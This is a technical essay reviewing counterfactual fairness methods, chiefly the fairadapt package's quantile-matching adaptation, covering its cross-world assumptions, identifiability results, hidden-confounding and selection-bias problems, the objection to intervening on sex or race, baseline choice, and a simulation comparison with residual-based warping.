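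Bodik's method is close to the best guess in this calculation. It takes the person's deviation from the prediction in their own world, multiplies it by an assumed correlation $\rho$, and rescales it if the two groups have different spreads. It then adds the result to the predicted outcome in the other world. The method also gives a prediction interval, whose width is multiplied by $\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$. With normal noise and $\rho = 1$, the method becomes quantile matching and the interval has zero width. fairadapt returns a single number, so it treats this step as completely certain.

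Bodik cites estimates of $\rho$ from more than 30 real datasets, all positive and typically above 0.5. For one dataset, on twins, the range is 0.5 to 0.7, where quantile matching has an error between 1 and 0.6. These estimates need further assumptions, because we never observe the same person's outcomes in both worlds. They also offer limited guidance on the effect of changing someone's sex. A blood-pressure drug, one of Bodik's examples, leaves most of a patient's body and life unchanged, but growing up as a different sex might not.

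### The authors' three arguments

Plečko and Meinshausen give three reasons for thinking that quantile preservation is sensible in questions of fairness.

**Quantile matching moves people as little as possible.** This is the optimal transport argument from the previous section. It gives a reason to prefer one convention to another when we know nothing else, but it provides no evidence about a particular person, because the true mechanism need not minimize change. In the model with $X = 2 - U$, the true average squared change is 4/3, compared with 1 under quantile matching.

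Fairadapt preserves order. If two people have the same values on all the ancestors of a variable, the one with the higher value of that variable still has the higher value after the protected attribute is changed. Plečko and Meinshausen find it hard to see how it could be fair for very successful people to lose their place within their group. Many people would share this view of how an analyst should construct a fair world, but as a claim about what would have happened, it only repeats the assumption that order is preserved. Suppose employers in some occupation pay tall men more but ignore women's height. Of two equally qualified men, the taller one earns more. If they had been women, the shorter man might well have earned more because of some other difference between them.

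**The noise stands for something stable.** A high rank might reflect effort, or genetic, parenting and social factors that would have been the same if the person had been born a different sex. This is the most substantial of the three arguments, because it describes a mechanism. Bodik, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Cross-World Assumption and Refining Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects*, offer a simple model for judging how far it goes. Split the noise in each world into a shared part $H$ and a part specific to that world, $e_0$ or $e_1$, with all three independent. The correlation is then

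$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(H)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(H) + \operatorname{Var}(e_0)}\,\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(H) + \operatorname{Var}(e_1)}}.$$

If the noise has the same variance in both worlds, $\rho$ is the share of that variance that comes from the stable part. By the calculation above, quantile matching beats the group mean only if stable traits account for more than half of the variance. Luck on the day of a test, a good teacher and a sympathetic assessor all contribute to the rest. Parenting might too, if parents treat sons and daughters differently.

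Besides being stable, the trait must work in the same direction in both worlds. In the model with $X = 2 - U$, a man would have the same $U$ if he were a woman, but his rank would reverse. A perfectly stable trait such as assertiveness has this effect if employers reward it in men and punish it in women. Bodik and colleagues give another case, in which the outcome is $\varepsilon$ with treatment and $\varepsilon^2$ without it. The noise is the same in both worlds, but for standard normal $\varepsilon$ the two outcomes are uncorrelated.

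Extra measurements can sometimes give a lower bound on the correlation. Suppose background variables, available for some of the people, explain a share $s$ of the noise variance in the same way in both worlds. The explained parts then contribute $s$ to the correlation. At worst, the unexplained parts move in exactly opposite directions and subtract $1 - s$, so the correlation is at least $2s - 1$. If we assume the unexplained parts are not negatively correlated, it is at least $s$. With $s = 0.7$, the lower bound is 0.4 without this assumption and 0.7 with it.

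This helps less for sex or race than for a drug. The extra variables must not be effects of the attribute, which leaves little besides family background. An analyst who had those variables for everyone would also add them to the causal graph as parents, and would then face the same question about the remaining noise.

### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid rejected cross-world assumptions altogether in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000), which Plečko and Meinshausen cite. Someone choosing between two treatments needs to know the distribution of outcomes under each, which experiments can provide. The relationship between one person's two outcomes does not affect the choice, and no experiment can reveal it, so Dawid argued that conclusions should not depend on it. He also objected to what he called fatalism, the idea that a person's response to every possible treatment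 is fixed in advance.

Dawid's objection applies fully to a fair twin understood as a statement about an individual. But people do ask what would have happened to one person, and sometimes they have to answer. Bodik mentions the "but-for" test in law, which is whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's action. A rejected applicant who alleges discrimination asks a similar question. Dawid's argument implies that the answer will rest partly on something other than data.

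For a university that only wants a fair predictor, the objection matters much less.

### What survives without the assumption

Plečko and Meinshausen prove two guarantees for any predictor $\hat Y$ that takes adapted data as its input. The population guarantee is the one already described for groups: with the resolvers at their observed values, predictions have the same distribution under $A = 0$ and $A = 1$. The individual guarantee is that, for every person, with noise terms $u$ and observed resolvers $r$,

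$$\hat Y_{A \leftarrow 0,\; R \leftarrow r}(u) = \hat Y_{A \leftarrow 1,\; R \leftarrow r}(u).$$

Only the individual guarantee needs quantile preservation.

The proof goes through the variables in causal order. With $A$ set to 0, each variable equals its quantile function evaluated at the parents' new values and at some rank. Under quantile preservation, that rank is the person's old rank, so the computed twin is the true counterfactual. Without quantile preservation, the rank may differ from the old one, but it is still uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the parents, so the variable still has the right conditional distribution. Repeating this for every variable gives the right joint distribution, so the predictions made from the adapted data also have the right distribution.

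In the small example, the men's adapted scores are uniform between 0 and 1 in both models, like the women's. If a university admits everyone with an adapted score above 0.5, it admits half of the women and half of the men, as demographic parity requires. When $X = 1 + U$, each man gets the decision he would have got as a woman. When $X = 2 - U$, a man with $U = 0.9$ has a score of 1.1 and an adapted score of 0.1, so the university rejects him. As a woman, he would have scored 0.9 and been admitted. Every other man, except those exactly at the threshold, also gets the opposite of the decision he would have got as a woman, even though the admission rates are the same in both models.

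With continuous variables, a person and their computed twin always receive the same prediction, whatever the person's true counterfactual is. Plečko and Meinshausen describe this individual-level property as counterfactual, but it holds by construction, including in the reversed example.

Both guarantees still need the right causal graph, no hidden common causes, and accurate estimates of the conditional distributions. Plečko and Meinshausen consider hidden common causes the biggest limitation of their method. The individual guarantee also needs continuous variables.

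### Theorems that give a unique answer

Several recent papers prove that one person's counterfactual is identifiable, meaning that every model of a certain kind that fits the data gives the same counterfactual. Each paper's assumptions rule out one of the two models in the small example, so these results don't contradict it.

*Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) studies mechanisms in which each value of the noise produces a different value of the variable when the parents are fixed. Additive noise is a special case. The paper proves that the counterfactual is unique if the noise is independent of the parents and the variable either always increases or always decreases with the noise. The direction must be the same for all parent values, which excludes the model with $X = 2 - U$. The formula derived in the proof is the one fairadapt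 uses.

*Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) restates the condition as a requirement that all models that fit the data recover the same noise, up to a relabelling that does not depend on the parents. In the small example, replacing $U$ with $1 - U$ for men only turns one model into the other. This relabelling depends on sex, so the two models give different counterfactuals.

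In some applications, there is good reason to expect a constant direction. In one test, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues estimated the download speed a video-streaming viewer would have had at another picture quality. A faster network link gives a higher speed at every picture quality, so the mechanism is increasing. When picture qualities were chosen at random, the squared error of their estimates was about 4% of that of a standard simulator, which assumes that picture quality has no effect on speed. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how the unmeasured causes of salary would affect the same person as a man and as a woman.

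Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues also have a theorem that does not assume a constant direction. It requires an observed variable that strongly shifts the distribution of the noise and affects the outcome in no other way. In the small example, suppose that people from richer families tend to have a higher $U$. Richer women then have higher scores. Richer men have higher scores if $X = 1 + U$ and lower scores if $X = 2 - U$, so the data now support one model over the other. But this works only if each person has a single noise term that is the same in both worlds. If part of the noise would have been different, the correlation among people with the same family income is again unknown.

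Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation*, assume directly that ranks are preserved, meaning that if one person is ahead of another with the same background variables in one world, that person is also ahead in the other. They prove that this assumption is enough to identify the counterfactual by quantile matching, and that it is slightly weaker than assuming the same noise and a constant direction. For instance, if the noise in one world were the cube of the noise in the other, the noise terms would differ but everyone's rank would be the same.

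Wu and colleagues also developed a new estimator, which had smaller errors for individuals than a dozen alternatives in simulations. The main simulations preserve ranks by design, because the noise with treatment is a multiple of the noise without it. The comparison therefore shows which method estimates best when ranks are preserved, but provides no evidence of how often that assumption holds.

#### Several dimensions at once

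Quantile matching needs a single ordering, and an outcome such as an image has none. For such outcomes, a one-to-one relationship between noise and outcome isn't enough to identify a person's counterfactual from data. Suppose the noise is a pair of independent standard normal variables and women's two features equal the noise. If men's features also equal the noise, a man with $(1, 0)$ would have had $(1, 0)$ as a woman. If men's features are instead the noise rotated a quarter-turn counterclockwise, he would have had $(0, -1)$. Rotation doesn't change the distribution of the pair, so both models fit the data equally well.

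De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, rule out such rotations by assuming that, for each set of parent values, an optimal transport map turns noise into outcomes. For a given noise distribution, and under conditions on the densities, only one such map exists. They compute it as a flow that gradually moves the noise to the outcomes (hence "dynamic"). To get a counterfactual, they run the flow backwards from the person's outcome to the noise, then forwards with the new parent values.

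They tested this with points on an ellipse. The noise is the ellipse's two axes, the parent is an angle, and the true counterfactuals trace out the rest of the curve. Their best model had an average error of 0.76%. An earlier model by Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, which lacked the transport restriction, had an error of 607% on the same test.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also state that the resulting map between groups preserves rank in several dimensions, meaning that the difference between two people's actual outcomes and the difference between their counterfactuals have a positive inner product. The map does not always have this property, because combining two maps that have it can produce one that lacks it. Take noise $(u_1, u_2)$ that is uniform on the unit square, with features $(u_1,\, 0.1u_2)$ for men and $(u_1 + 0.9u_2,\, 0.9u_1 + u_2)$ for women. Both maps from noise to features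 are optimal transport maps. If one man's features differ from another's by $(0.1, -0.05)$, their counterfactual features differ by $(-0.35, -0.41)$, and the inner product is −0.0145. The counterfactual is still unique under the paper's assumptions, but what it means for a person to keep their rank is much less clear in more than one dimension.

fairadapt avoids the rotation problem by handling one variable at a time and giving each its own independent noise term. The one-dimensional theorem then applies to every round, at the price of needing a causal order.

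### A range of answers, or a fresh draw

If the data leave several answers open, one option is to report them all. According to Fernandes Machado and colleagues, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) do this by constructing sets of counterfactuals compatible with the data, without committing to a single structural model. Fernandes Machado and colleagues regard their own sequential transport as a way to select one interpretable member of such a set. Fairadapt also selects one interpretable member.

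The set can be very wide. For the man with a score of 1.9 in the small example, it contains every value from 0 to 1. Some statements about groups are also left open. We know that being male raises scores by 1 point on average, but not what share of men gain more than 1.5 points. That share is 0% if $X = 1 + U$ and 25% if $X = 2 - U$, and other ways of pairing the two distributions bring it arbitrarily close to 50%. As a compromise, Bodik suggests choosing a plausible range for the correlation, repeating the calculation across it, and seeing whether the conclusion changes. For the man in the admission example, correlations between 0.5 and 1 would give an expected final score as a woman between 2.5 and 5. All of these are far below his actual 10, so it looks fairly safe to conclude that he would have scored lower as a woman, but not to say by how much.

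Another response is to treat only some of the noise as part of the person. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) consider a student whose underlying ability $V$ is independent of sex. Coursework depends on ability, sex and passing disturbances, such as a noisy neighbour. To construct the counterfactual, they infer the student's ability, change the sex, and draw new coursework at random from the distribution for students with that ability and the new sex, so the original disturbances don't carry over.

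Under this definition, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity at every level of ability. Among students of equal ability, the predictions must have the same distribution for men and women. This is a condition on groups, so one can check it with data if one knows each student's ability.

Generali Lince and colleagues still match ranks, but to adjust predictions. Their method finds a student's rank among the predictions for students of the same sex and ability, then replaces the student's prediction with the average of the predictions for men and women at that rank, weighted by group size. They prove that both the remaining unfairness and the loss of accuracy shrink roughly with the cube root of the number of records, so halving either takes about eight times as much data.

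The untestable assumption is now about how ability is defined. Generali Lince and colleagues assume that a known formula gives a student's ability exactly from observed features and sex. They also have to decide what counts as ability and what as disturbance. If nothing about the student is stable, their requirement reduces to ordinary demographic parity. If ability and sex completely determine the coursework, there is nothing left to redraw, and the student again has a single counterfactual.

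## What must be true of the causal graph, and can sex or race be intervened on?

Even if everyone would keep their ranks after a change of sex, fairadapt could still give a man the wrong fair twin, because the causal graph determines whom it ranks him against. A missing arrow, an unmeasured common cause, or a dataset that leaves out many of the women can put him in the wrong comparison group.

Data can contradict parts of a causal graph but can't confirm all of it. In *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023) assume that their graphs are correct, and warn that this assumption may be optimistic and can't be tested. They chose the graph in their credit example for illustration, without evidence for it. Plečko and Meinshausen acknowledge that readers may suspect hidden common causes in their graph for the COMPAS data.

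### What the package relaxed

The 2020 method required that $A$ have no causes in the graph and that the noise terms be independent of one another. The first condition rules out attributes such as education or socio-economic status, which have causes of their own. Together, the two conditions imply that the men, had they been women, would have looked like the actual women:

$$P(X_{A \leftarrow 0} \mid A = 1) = P(X \mid A = 0).$$

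Statisticians call this property ignorability. It allows fairadapt to use real women as the target for the men's adapted data. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) points out that researchers normally expect ignorability only in a randomised trial, where people are assigned to treatment by chance.

The 2024 package relaxes both conditions. Users can declare that two variables have correlated noise terms, usually because of a hidden common cause, and the graph shows this as a double-headed arrow. Suppose private coaching raises both the test score and the final score, and grades affect the final score only through the test. Among applicants with equal test scores, grades still help predict the final score, because those with weaker grades probably had more coaching. Ranking applicants only against others with the same test score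 would ignore the information in their grades.

The package therefore conditions on a larger set, the extended parents. Let $C(V)$ contain $V$ and every variable connected to it by a chain of double-headed arrows. The extended parents of $V$ are

$$\big(C(V) \cup pa(C(V))\big) \cap an(V),$$

where $pa$ stands for parents and $an$ for ancestors. For the final score in the coaching example, this gives sex, grades and test. Users who know the causal order but not the individual arrows can supply just the order, and the package then conditions each variable on all its ancestors. Plečko and colleagues expect a correct graph to work better than this in linear models, because it leaves fewer variables to condition on.

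The package also allows paths into $A$. Its graph for the government salary data has a double-headed arrow between sex and the demographic variables, which include age and race. fairadapt leaves those variables unchanged, so any part of the salary gap that comes from age remains after adaptation, and demographic parity fails. Plečko and colleagues list removing such spurious associations as future work.

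### When a hidden common cause biases the fair twin

For models with correlated noise, Plečko and colleagues give two conditions under which the data and the causal graph determine the distribution that fairadapt needs. The conditions rely on a 2002 theorem by Jin Tian and Judea Pearl.

- No chain of double-headed arrows connects $A$ to any of its children, the variables that it directly affects.
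- No such chain connects a resolving variable to any of its children.

The worked admission example shows why resolving variables need their own condition. The man had grades of 3, a test score of 4 and a final score of 10, with noise terms of 1, 1.5 and 2. Suppose that, unknown to the analyst, coaching gives the noise terms of the test and the final score a correlation of 0.5.

| | No resolver | Test resolving |
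|---|---|---|
| Average final score of men with his grades and test score | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| His lead over them | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Average final score of women with his twin's grades and test score | 3.75 | 6.75 |
| Twin's final score from fairadapt | 5 | 8 |
| True counterfactual | 5 | 7 |

With no resolver, the hidden cause does not bias the estimate. His twin's test score of 2 is 1.5 points above the average for women with grades of 1, just as his own is 1.5 points above the average for men with grades of 3. On average, the women in the comparison therefore had as much coaching as he did.

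If the test is a resolver, his twin keeps the test score of 4, which is 3.5 points above the average for women with grades of 1. Women who did that well had far more coaching than he did, and the coaching also raised their final scores. fairadapt includes this increase in his twin's final score, which makes it one point too high.

The package can stop with an error if the analyst declares the hidden cause, but it returns 8 if the analyst doesn't know about it. A hidden cause that $A$ shares with one of its children is worse, because it can bias the twin even without resolvers.

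The package also can't handle some graphs that meet the conditions above. In a front-door graph, for example, $A$ and the outcome share a hidden cause, but $A$ affects the outcome only through a measured mediator that has no hidden causes. An analyst can estimate the effect of $A$ on the mediator and of the mediator on the outcome separately, then combine them, but fairadapt does not support this calculation.

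### Enough people to compare with

Each round of the adaptation also needs people in the baseline group with the same parent values as the twin. Adapted values rarely cause a problem, as the worked example showed. The risk comes from values that fairadapt does not change, which are those of the resolvers and of variables that do not descend from $A$.

Estimating a counterfactual for the 64-year-old man in the salary data requires data on women of about 64. If the analyst also treats occupation and weekly hours as resolving variables, those women must also do the same job for the same hours. If there are none, a quantile forest still returns a number, based on whichever women its trees group with his counterfactual twin.

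### How much could hidden causes matter?

Researchers can't measure a hidden cause, but they can estimate how wrong the results would be if one existed. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, train a predictor that is counterfactually fair if the noise terms are independent. They then refit the causal model with correlated noise terms, compute each person's counterfactual from it, and feed the counterfactual to the original predictor. They measure unfairness as the average squared difference between the predictions for each person and for that person's counterfactual. The analyst sets a limit on the correlation, and the method finds the greatest unfairness within that limit.

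Kilbertus and colleagues tried this on US law students, with race as the protected attribute and college grades and admission test scores as the features. Unfairness jumped as the correlation moved away from zero, rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then jumped again. They suspect that the first jump comes from a slightly wrong model and the last from numerical instability. A second experiment used a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service to predict health from satisfaction with job, manager and organisation. The pattern was similar with three pairs of noise terms to correlate.

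In both experiments, two ordinary predictors, one that used race as an input and one that did not, had higher unfairness than the fair predictor at any correlation. This comparison is weaker than it looks because "unfairness" was measured differently for the ordinary predictors, as the distance between their predictions and the fair predictor's.

The setting also limits the effect a hidden cause can have. In a purely linear version with unlimited data, the measure would be zero at every correlation, for the same reason that the twin was correct in the "no resolver" column above. A hidden cause of grades and test scores changes how much grades appear to affect test scores, but not the total effect of race on either. The method also assumes additive, normally distributed noise, and its results are not error bars for fairadapt.

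*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* considers the many causal models that could have generated the data, rather than using a single correlation. It reports an interval that contains the fairness measure for 95% of these models. Applied to COMPAS scores, with race coded as Black or not, the approach showed that different definitions of counterfactual fairness can lead to different conclusions. An analyst therefore has to choose a definition before interpreting the interval.

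### Who gets into the data

A causal graph that is correct for a whole population may not be correct for the people in a particular dataset. The Adult income dataset, for example, covers 48,842 people from a 1994 US census database. Plečko and Meinshausen, like others before them, use a graph with no link between sex and age or between sex and race. But in the data, women are more likely than men to be in their early twenties and more likely to be Black.

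Plečko and Meinshausen attribute this to sampling. To make the data fit the graph, they kept only white people. They then dropped men at random until the age distributions matched, because men outnumbered women at every age. This left 26,052 records, about 53% of the original file.

Matching removes the differences in age and race, but selection has other effects. The file includes only people with positive working hours and earnings above $100. Some of the men in it would probably have had no paid work if they had been women, and so would have had no record. fairadapt still gives each of them a twin among the women who did have paid work.

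Assuming that sex at birth is as good as random in the whole population, Fawkes and colleagues prove that no model with independent noise terms and a parentless $A$ can give the true counterfactuals for the full Adult data. They calculate from population figures that women are about 0.48 times as likely as men to be in the dataset. If ignorability held within the dataset, a woman would have been about 2.1 times as likely to be included had she been a man. But every woman in the census who meets the inclusion rules is certain to be included, so her probability of inclusion as a man would have to exceed 200%, which is impossible.

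Dropping men at random changes the ratio, so this proof does not directly apply to the 26,052 records. But Fawkes and colleagues warn that passing their test is not evidence that ignorability holds. The matching also can't identify which of the remaining men would have been out of work as women.

Their example of disability shows how unfair matching ranks can be. Suppose a disability halves the hours a person can study. Someone who still manages to apply to law school is probably exceptional, and without the disability would have outperformed most other applicants. Yet if this person ranks in the middle of the disabled applicants, matching ranks produces a twin in the middle of the non-disabled applicants, and a predictor that uses the twin treats this person as average.

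Under such selection, the method still delivers demographic parity among the people in the dataset, but a counterfactually fair predictor might not satisfy demographic parity. Plečko and colleagues name selection bias as an open problem for the package.

### The objection to changing sex or race

Some critics doubt that "what would have happened had he been a woman?" is a clear question, although the discussion so far has assumed that it has an answer, which data may or may not reveal. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2019 that counterfactual accounts of discrimination wrongly treat race as something one could switch while leaving the rest of the person unchanged. Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) and Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart (2021) extended this criticism to fairness in machine learning.

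Fawkes and colleagues describe two views of race that each cause problems for the causal model, and they left race out of their own analysis for this reason. On the view they call most popular in the social sciences, racial categories are a social reality, inseparable from a history of unequal resources and opportunities. Poor schools or low family wealth are then part of what it means to belong to a race in a given society, so nobody can hold them fixed while changing race. A graph with an arrow from race to schooling represents the two as separate variables, although they may be partly the same thing.

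On the other view, race is a trait that a child has at birth and that one can at least imagine changing alone. But a child's race is correlated with the parents' education, the family's income and the neighbourhood, none of which it caused. These affect almost everything that happens later, so unless the data include them, they act as hidden common causes of race and the variables it directly affects, and the package's first condition fails. Adding the parents' race to the graph only raises the same problem for the parents.

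For sex, the second difficulty is smaller, because sex at birth is close to random in the general population. The first remains, and the counterfactual also depends on when sex is changed. If the man had been a woman from birth, his schooling, grades and test score could all have been different. If only the sex on his application had been different, his grades and test score would already exist, so the right calculation would change $A$ alone. In the worked example, the final score is 5 if sex is changed from birth and 9 if it is changed only on the application.

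### Replies that avoid the switch

Bothmann and colleagues respond by intervening only on the mediators and the outcome, leaving the protected attribute $A$ as it is. They use what they call rank-preserving interventional distributions to reach the FiND world, in which $A$ has no causal effect on the outcome. The idea of this world comes from earlier work by Ludwig Bothmann, Kristina Peters and Bernd Bischl.

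In the credit example, men are the reference group. If a woman's loan amount has a certain rank among women of her age, it is replaced by the amount at the same rank among men of that age. Her savings and credit risk change in the same way. She remains a woman, but her data become what they would be in a world where gender made no difference.

For continuous variables, this is the same arithmetic as fairadapt's with men as the baseline, although Bothmann and colleagues estimate it with residual-based warping instead of quantile regression. But the result has a different meaning, because it no longer describes the woman as she would have been if she were a man. They call the approach "quasi-individual" because nobody can identify the effect on one person exactly.

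The reply still depends on the causal model. A world without effects of gender makes sense only if gender has effects in this one, so the arrows from gender still need a meaning, and the graph still has to be right. Bothmann and colleagues also remove every path from $A$ to the outcome, which they think fits anti-discrimination law better than sorting paths into fair and unfair ones. A user who considers some of those paths fair has no equivalent of a resolver to keep them.

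In their 2026 paper on sequential transport, Fernandes Machado and colleagues make no causal claim unless further assumptions hold. They draw race without parents in the causal graph "by convention", meaning only that they do not model where it comes from. Without those assumptions, a defendant's twin is just a record at the corresponding place in the other group's distribution.

This meets the objection because describing a difference between groups doesn't require changing anyone's race. But the description can't show that race caused any part of the difference, which includes differences due to family background and other factors. It also can't show what would have happened to a rejected applicant if her race had been different. The causal order of the mediators still matters.

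A third possibility is to change whatever led to a person's sex or race. In a *backtracking* counterfactual, every equation in the causal model stays the same, and the alternative results from different background conditions. *Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) illustrates how this differs from an intervention with a factory where one stop signal has halted two production lines. If someone had intervened to keep the first line running, the signal would still have stopped the second. Under backtracking, the first line would have kept running because the signal was never given, so the second would have kept running too.

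Their method starts from the noise terms compatible with what happened and moves them as little as possible, in average squared distance, to values that make the alternative true. The paper mentions fairness only in passing, but we can work out what the method would do in fairadapt's basic model, where $A$ has no parents and has its own independent noise term. The smallest change alters only that term, so the result is the same as setting $A$ directly.

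Backtracking gives a different answer only if the graph includes causes of $A$, such as ancestry for race. If family wealth and neighbourhood share those causes, they would change too, which is closer to how race works in a society. But the counterfactual person would then no longer have the same background, which was the reason for regarding the twin as the same person. Liu and colleagues also assume that the analyst knows the graph, the equations and the distribution of the noise, and the answer depends on how the analyst measures distance between backgrounds.

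### Which group should be the baseline?

Both fairadapt and the FiND approach need a reference group, and the choice of group can affect decisions more than any detail of the estimation. In Plečko and Meinshausen's example of reoffending on parole, recorded reoffending is lower among white people, so adapting everyone to the white baseline leads to fewer predictions of reoffending than adapting everyone to the non-white baseline.

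In the worked admission model, women's final scores average 0 and men's average 5. Everyone's adapted scores average 0 with women as the baseline and 5 with men as the baseline. If the university admits anyone whose adapted final score is above 5, it admits half of all applicants under the men's baseline and fewer than 1% under the women's. Both policies treat the sexes equally, and neither the data nor the fairness criterion gives a reason to choose one over the other.

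If the university has a fixed number of places, the choice of baseline matters much less, because in this model changing it adds the same 5 points to everyone's score and the same people get in. Bothmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated credit data. Reversing the direction of the adaptation shifted the general level of the predictions, but people's ranks under the two baselines had an average correlation of 0.96 with their method and 0.98 with fairadapt. They regard either group, or something in between, as an equally valid reference, and recommend adapting the smaller group to the larger one because the larger group's distributions are easier to estimate.

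One compromise, proposed by Plečko and Meinshausen, is to average the predictions from both baselines. In the admission model, averaging the two adapted scores gives an overall mean of 2.5, and about 11% of applicants pass the threshold of 5. With equal numbers of men and women, the original scores also average 2.5, so the adjustment doesn't change the overall mean. If 80% of applicants were men, the original average would be 4, and the same procedure would lower it by 1.5 points.

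## How close do the estimates come to the truth in simulations?

Simulations can produce a person's true counterfactual, which real data never contain. A researcher writes down the equations, draws the person's noise terms and computes the record, then changes $A$ and computes the record again with the same noise terms. The second record is the true counterfactual. The researcher gives fairadapt only the first record and can then compare its estimate with the second.

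An estimate can be close to the truth in three different ways:

- **Distribution**: the adapted records as a group look like the true counterfactual records.
- **Gap**: a model that uses the adapted records gives both groups the same average prediction.
- **Individuals**: each person's adapted values, or the predictions based on them, are close to that person's own true ones, or at least in the right order.

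A method can pass the first two tests and fail the third. Suppose fairadapt found the true counterfactual of every man in the admission example, and we then shuffled these records at random among the men. The set of records would be the same, so the distribution would still be exactly right and the gap would still be zero, but nearly every man would have another man's counterfactual.

### Residual-based warping, the main rival

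The most detailed simulations compare fairadapt with residual-based warping, which Bothmann and colleagues introduced in 2023. For given parent values, fairadapt estimates a whole distribution, while residual-based warping estimates only one typical value and gets a person's rank from the distance between that value and the person's actual value.

Their example is a credit application, with men as the baseline, so the method changes the women's data. To adapt the amount a woman wants to borrow, it takes five steps:

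1. Fit a model that predicts the amount from age among women, and another among men.
2. Compute everyone's residual, which is the actual amount minus the prediction of their own group's model.
3. Find the rank of the woman's residual among all women's residuals.
4. Find the men's residual at the same rank.
5. Add that residual to the amount that the men's model predicts for someone of her age.

For variables further down the graph, step 5 uses the values already adapted.

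In the worked admission example, this gives the same twin as fairadapt, because a man's rank among all men's residuals equals his rank among men with the same parent values.

The two methods differ when the spread of a variable depends on its parents, because step 3 ranks a woman against women of every age. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that women's residuals have a standard deviation of 1 among the young and 3 among the old, and that there are as many young women as old women. Men's residuals have a standard deviation of 1 at every age. A young woman with a residual of 2 is at the 98th percentile of young women, so with accurate estimates fairadapt would give her a residual of 2 among young men. She is at the 86th percentile of women of all ages, so residual-based warping would give her a residual of 1.1.

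For a yes-or-no variable, the models predict a probability, and the residual is the actual 0 or 1 minus that probability. The warped value can be any number from −1 to 2. The method passes this number on to later steps and rounds it to 0 or 1 only where a hard label is needed, so it requires no random draw, unlike fairadapt.

### The credit simulation

Bothmann and colleagues simulated loan applicants, recording each one's gender, age, loan amount, whether they have small savings, and whether they are a good credit risk. About 31% of the applicants are women. Gender and age both affect amount, savings and risk. In the true fair world, the women's values for these three variables come from the men's distributions.

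They ran the simulation 1,000 times, each time with 10,000 training and 1,000 test cases. In every run they adapted the data with both methods and fitted a logistic regression to predict credit risk. They then repeated the exercise with simulated data in which gender also affects the age at which people apply, but gave the methods a wrong graph with no arrow from gender to age.

| | fairadapt, right graph | Warping, right graph | fairadapt, arrow missing | Warping, arrow missing |
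|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a significant difference from the true distribution: amount | 8.8% | 0% | 12% | 17% |
| The same for savings | 27.6% | 0.4% | 93% | 4% |
| The same for risk | 17.9% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Gap in predicted risk before adaptation | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| Gap after adaptation | 0.001 | −0.002 | 0.056 | 0.036 |
| Middle 95% of runs | −0.027 to 0.029 | −0.015 to 0.012 | 0.024 to 0.088 | 0.020 to 0.051 |
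| Rank correlation with the truth | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

With the right graph, fairadapt did clearly worse than its rival at matching the true distribution, especially on the two yes-or-no variables. The tests used a 5% significance level, but even a perfect method would probably fail less than 5% of the time, because the same random seed generated both worlds and the samples are not independent. A pass also doesn't prove a close match. With 1,000 records in each sample, the test for loan amount detects a difference only if the share of people below some amount differs by about 6 percentage points or more.

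Both methods removed almost all of the average gap of 11 percentage points. A single run was less dependable with fairadapt, where the middle 95% of results covered a range twice as wide as with the other method.

For each person, Bothmann and colleagues took the difference between the real-world prediction and the fair-world prediction. They computed this difference once with the estimated fair world and once with the true one, then compared how the two versions ranked people. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 for fairadapt and 0.89 for warping.

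Even with these correlations, a list of the people who lose most from discrimination would contain many errors. If the two sets of differences were jointly normal, about six in ten of the people in fairadapt's most disadvantaged tenth would belong there at a rank correlation of 0.81, and about seven in ten at 0.89.

Bothmann and colleagues also tested whether the average estimated difference equalled the average true difference. Among women, the two did not differ significantly in 81% of runs with warping, but in only 49% of runs with fairadapt.

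In an appendix, Bothmann and colleagues counted how many of five group comparisons each method passed. The comparisons cover accuracy, precision, true and false positive rates, and the share of positive predictions. A method passes a comparison if the women's figure is within about 5% of the men's. Warping passed 4.7 on average and fairadapt 4.3, compared with 1.4 for the original data. The true fair world passed only 4.6, so small differences mean little. When the methods instead adapted men to the women's distribution, fairadapt still passed 4.3 but warping only 2.5. After warping in this direction, the false positive rates were far apart, and the differences in accuracy, precision and true positive rate were close to or above the 5% limit. They think such comparisons neither prove nor disprove that a method works. Still, the ranking of the two methods depends on the direction of adaptation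 and on the measure.

### Was it a fair contest?

Bothmann and colleagues developed residual-based warping themselves, and three features of their design favoured it.

Most importantly, warping used the right kind of model for the simulated data. It used gamma regressions for the amounts, which follow a gamma distribution, and logistic regressions for the yes-or-no variables, which follow logistic models. An analyst with real data would not know which kind of model was right. fairadapt had to learn the same relationships with a general-purpose forest.

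They also ran fairadapt with its default settings, without the tuning by quantile loss that its developers recommend. Fairadapt draws yes-or-no variables at random, which adds noise to every individual result and lowers the rank correlation even if the estimated probabilities are perfect. Users will face this third disadvantage too, because it comes from fairadapt itself, while the first two come from the simulation.

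The comparison included only fairadapt's default forest, so we also learn little from it about the package's other estimators. Linear quantile regression might have done better on loan amount. *Privilege Scores* uses a closely related simulation in which every quantile of the amount is proportional to $e^{0.005 \times \text{age}}$. Between the ages of 20 and 60, this curve departs from a straight line by only about half a percent, so a linear model would fit almost perfectly. It is less clear that linear quantile regression would help with savings and risk, where fairadapt did worst.

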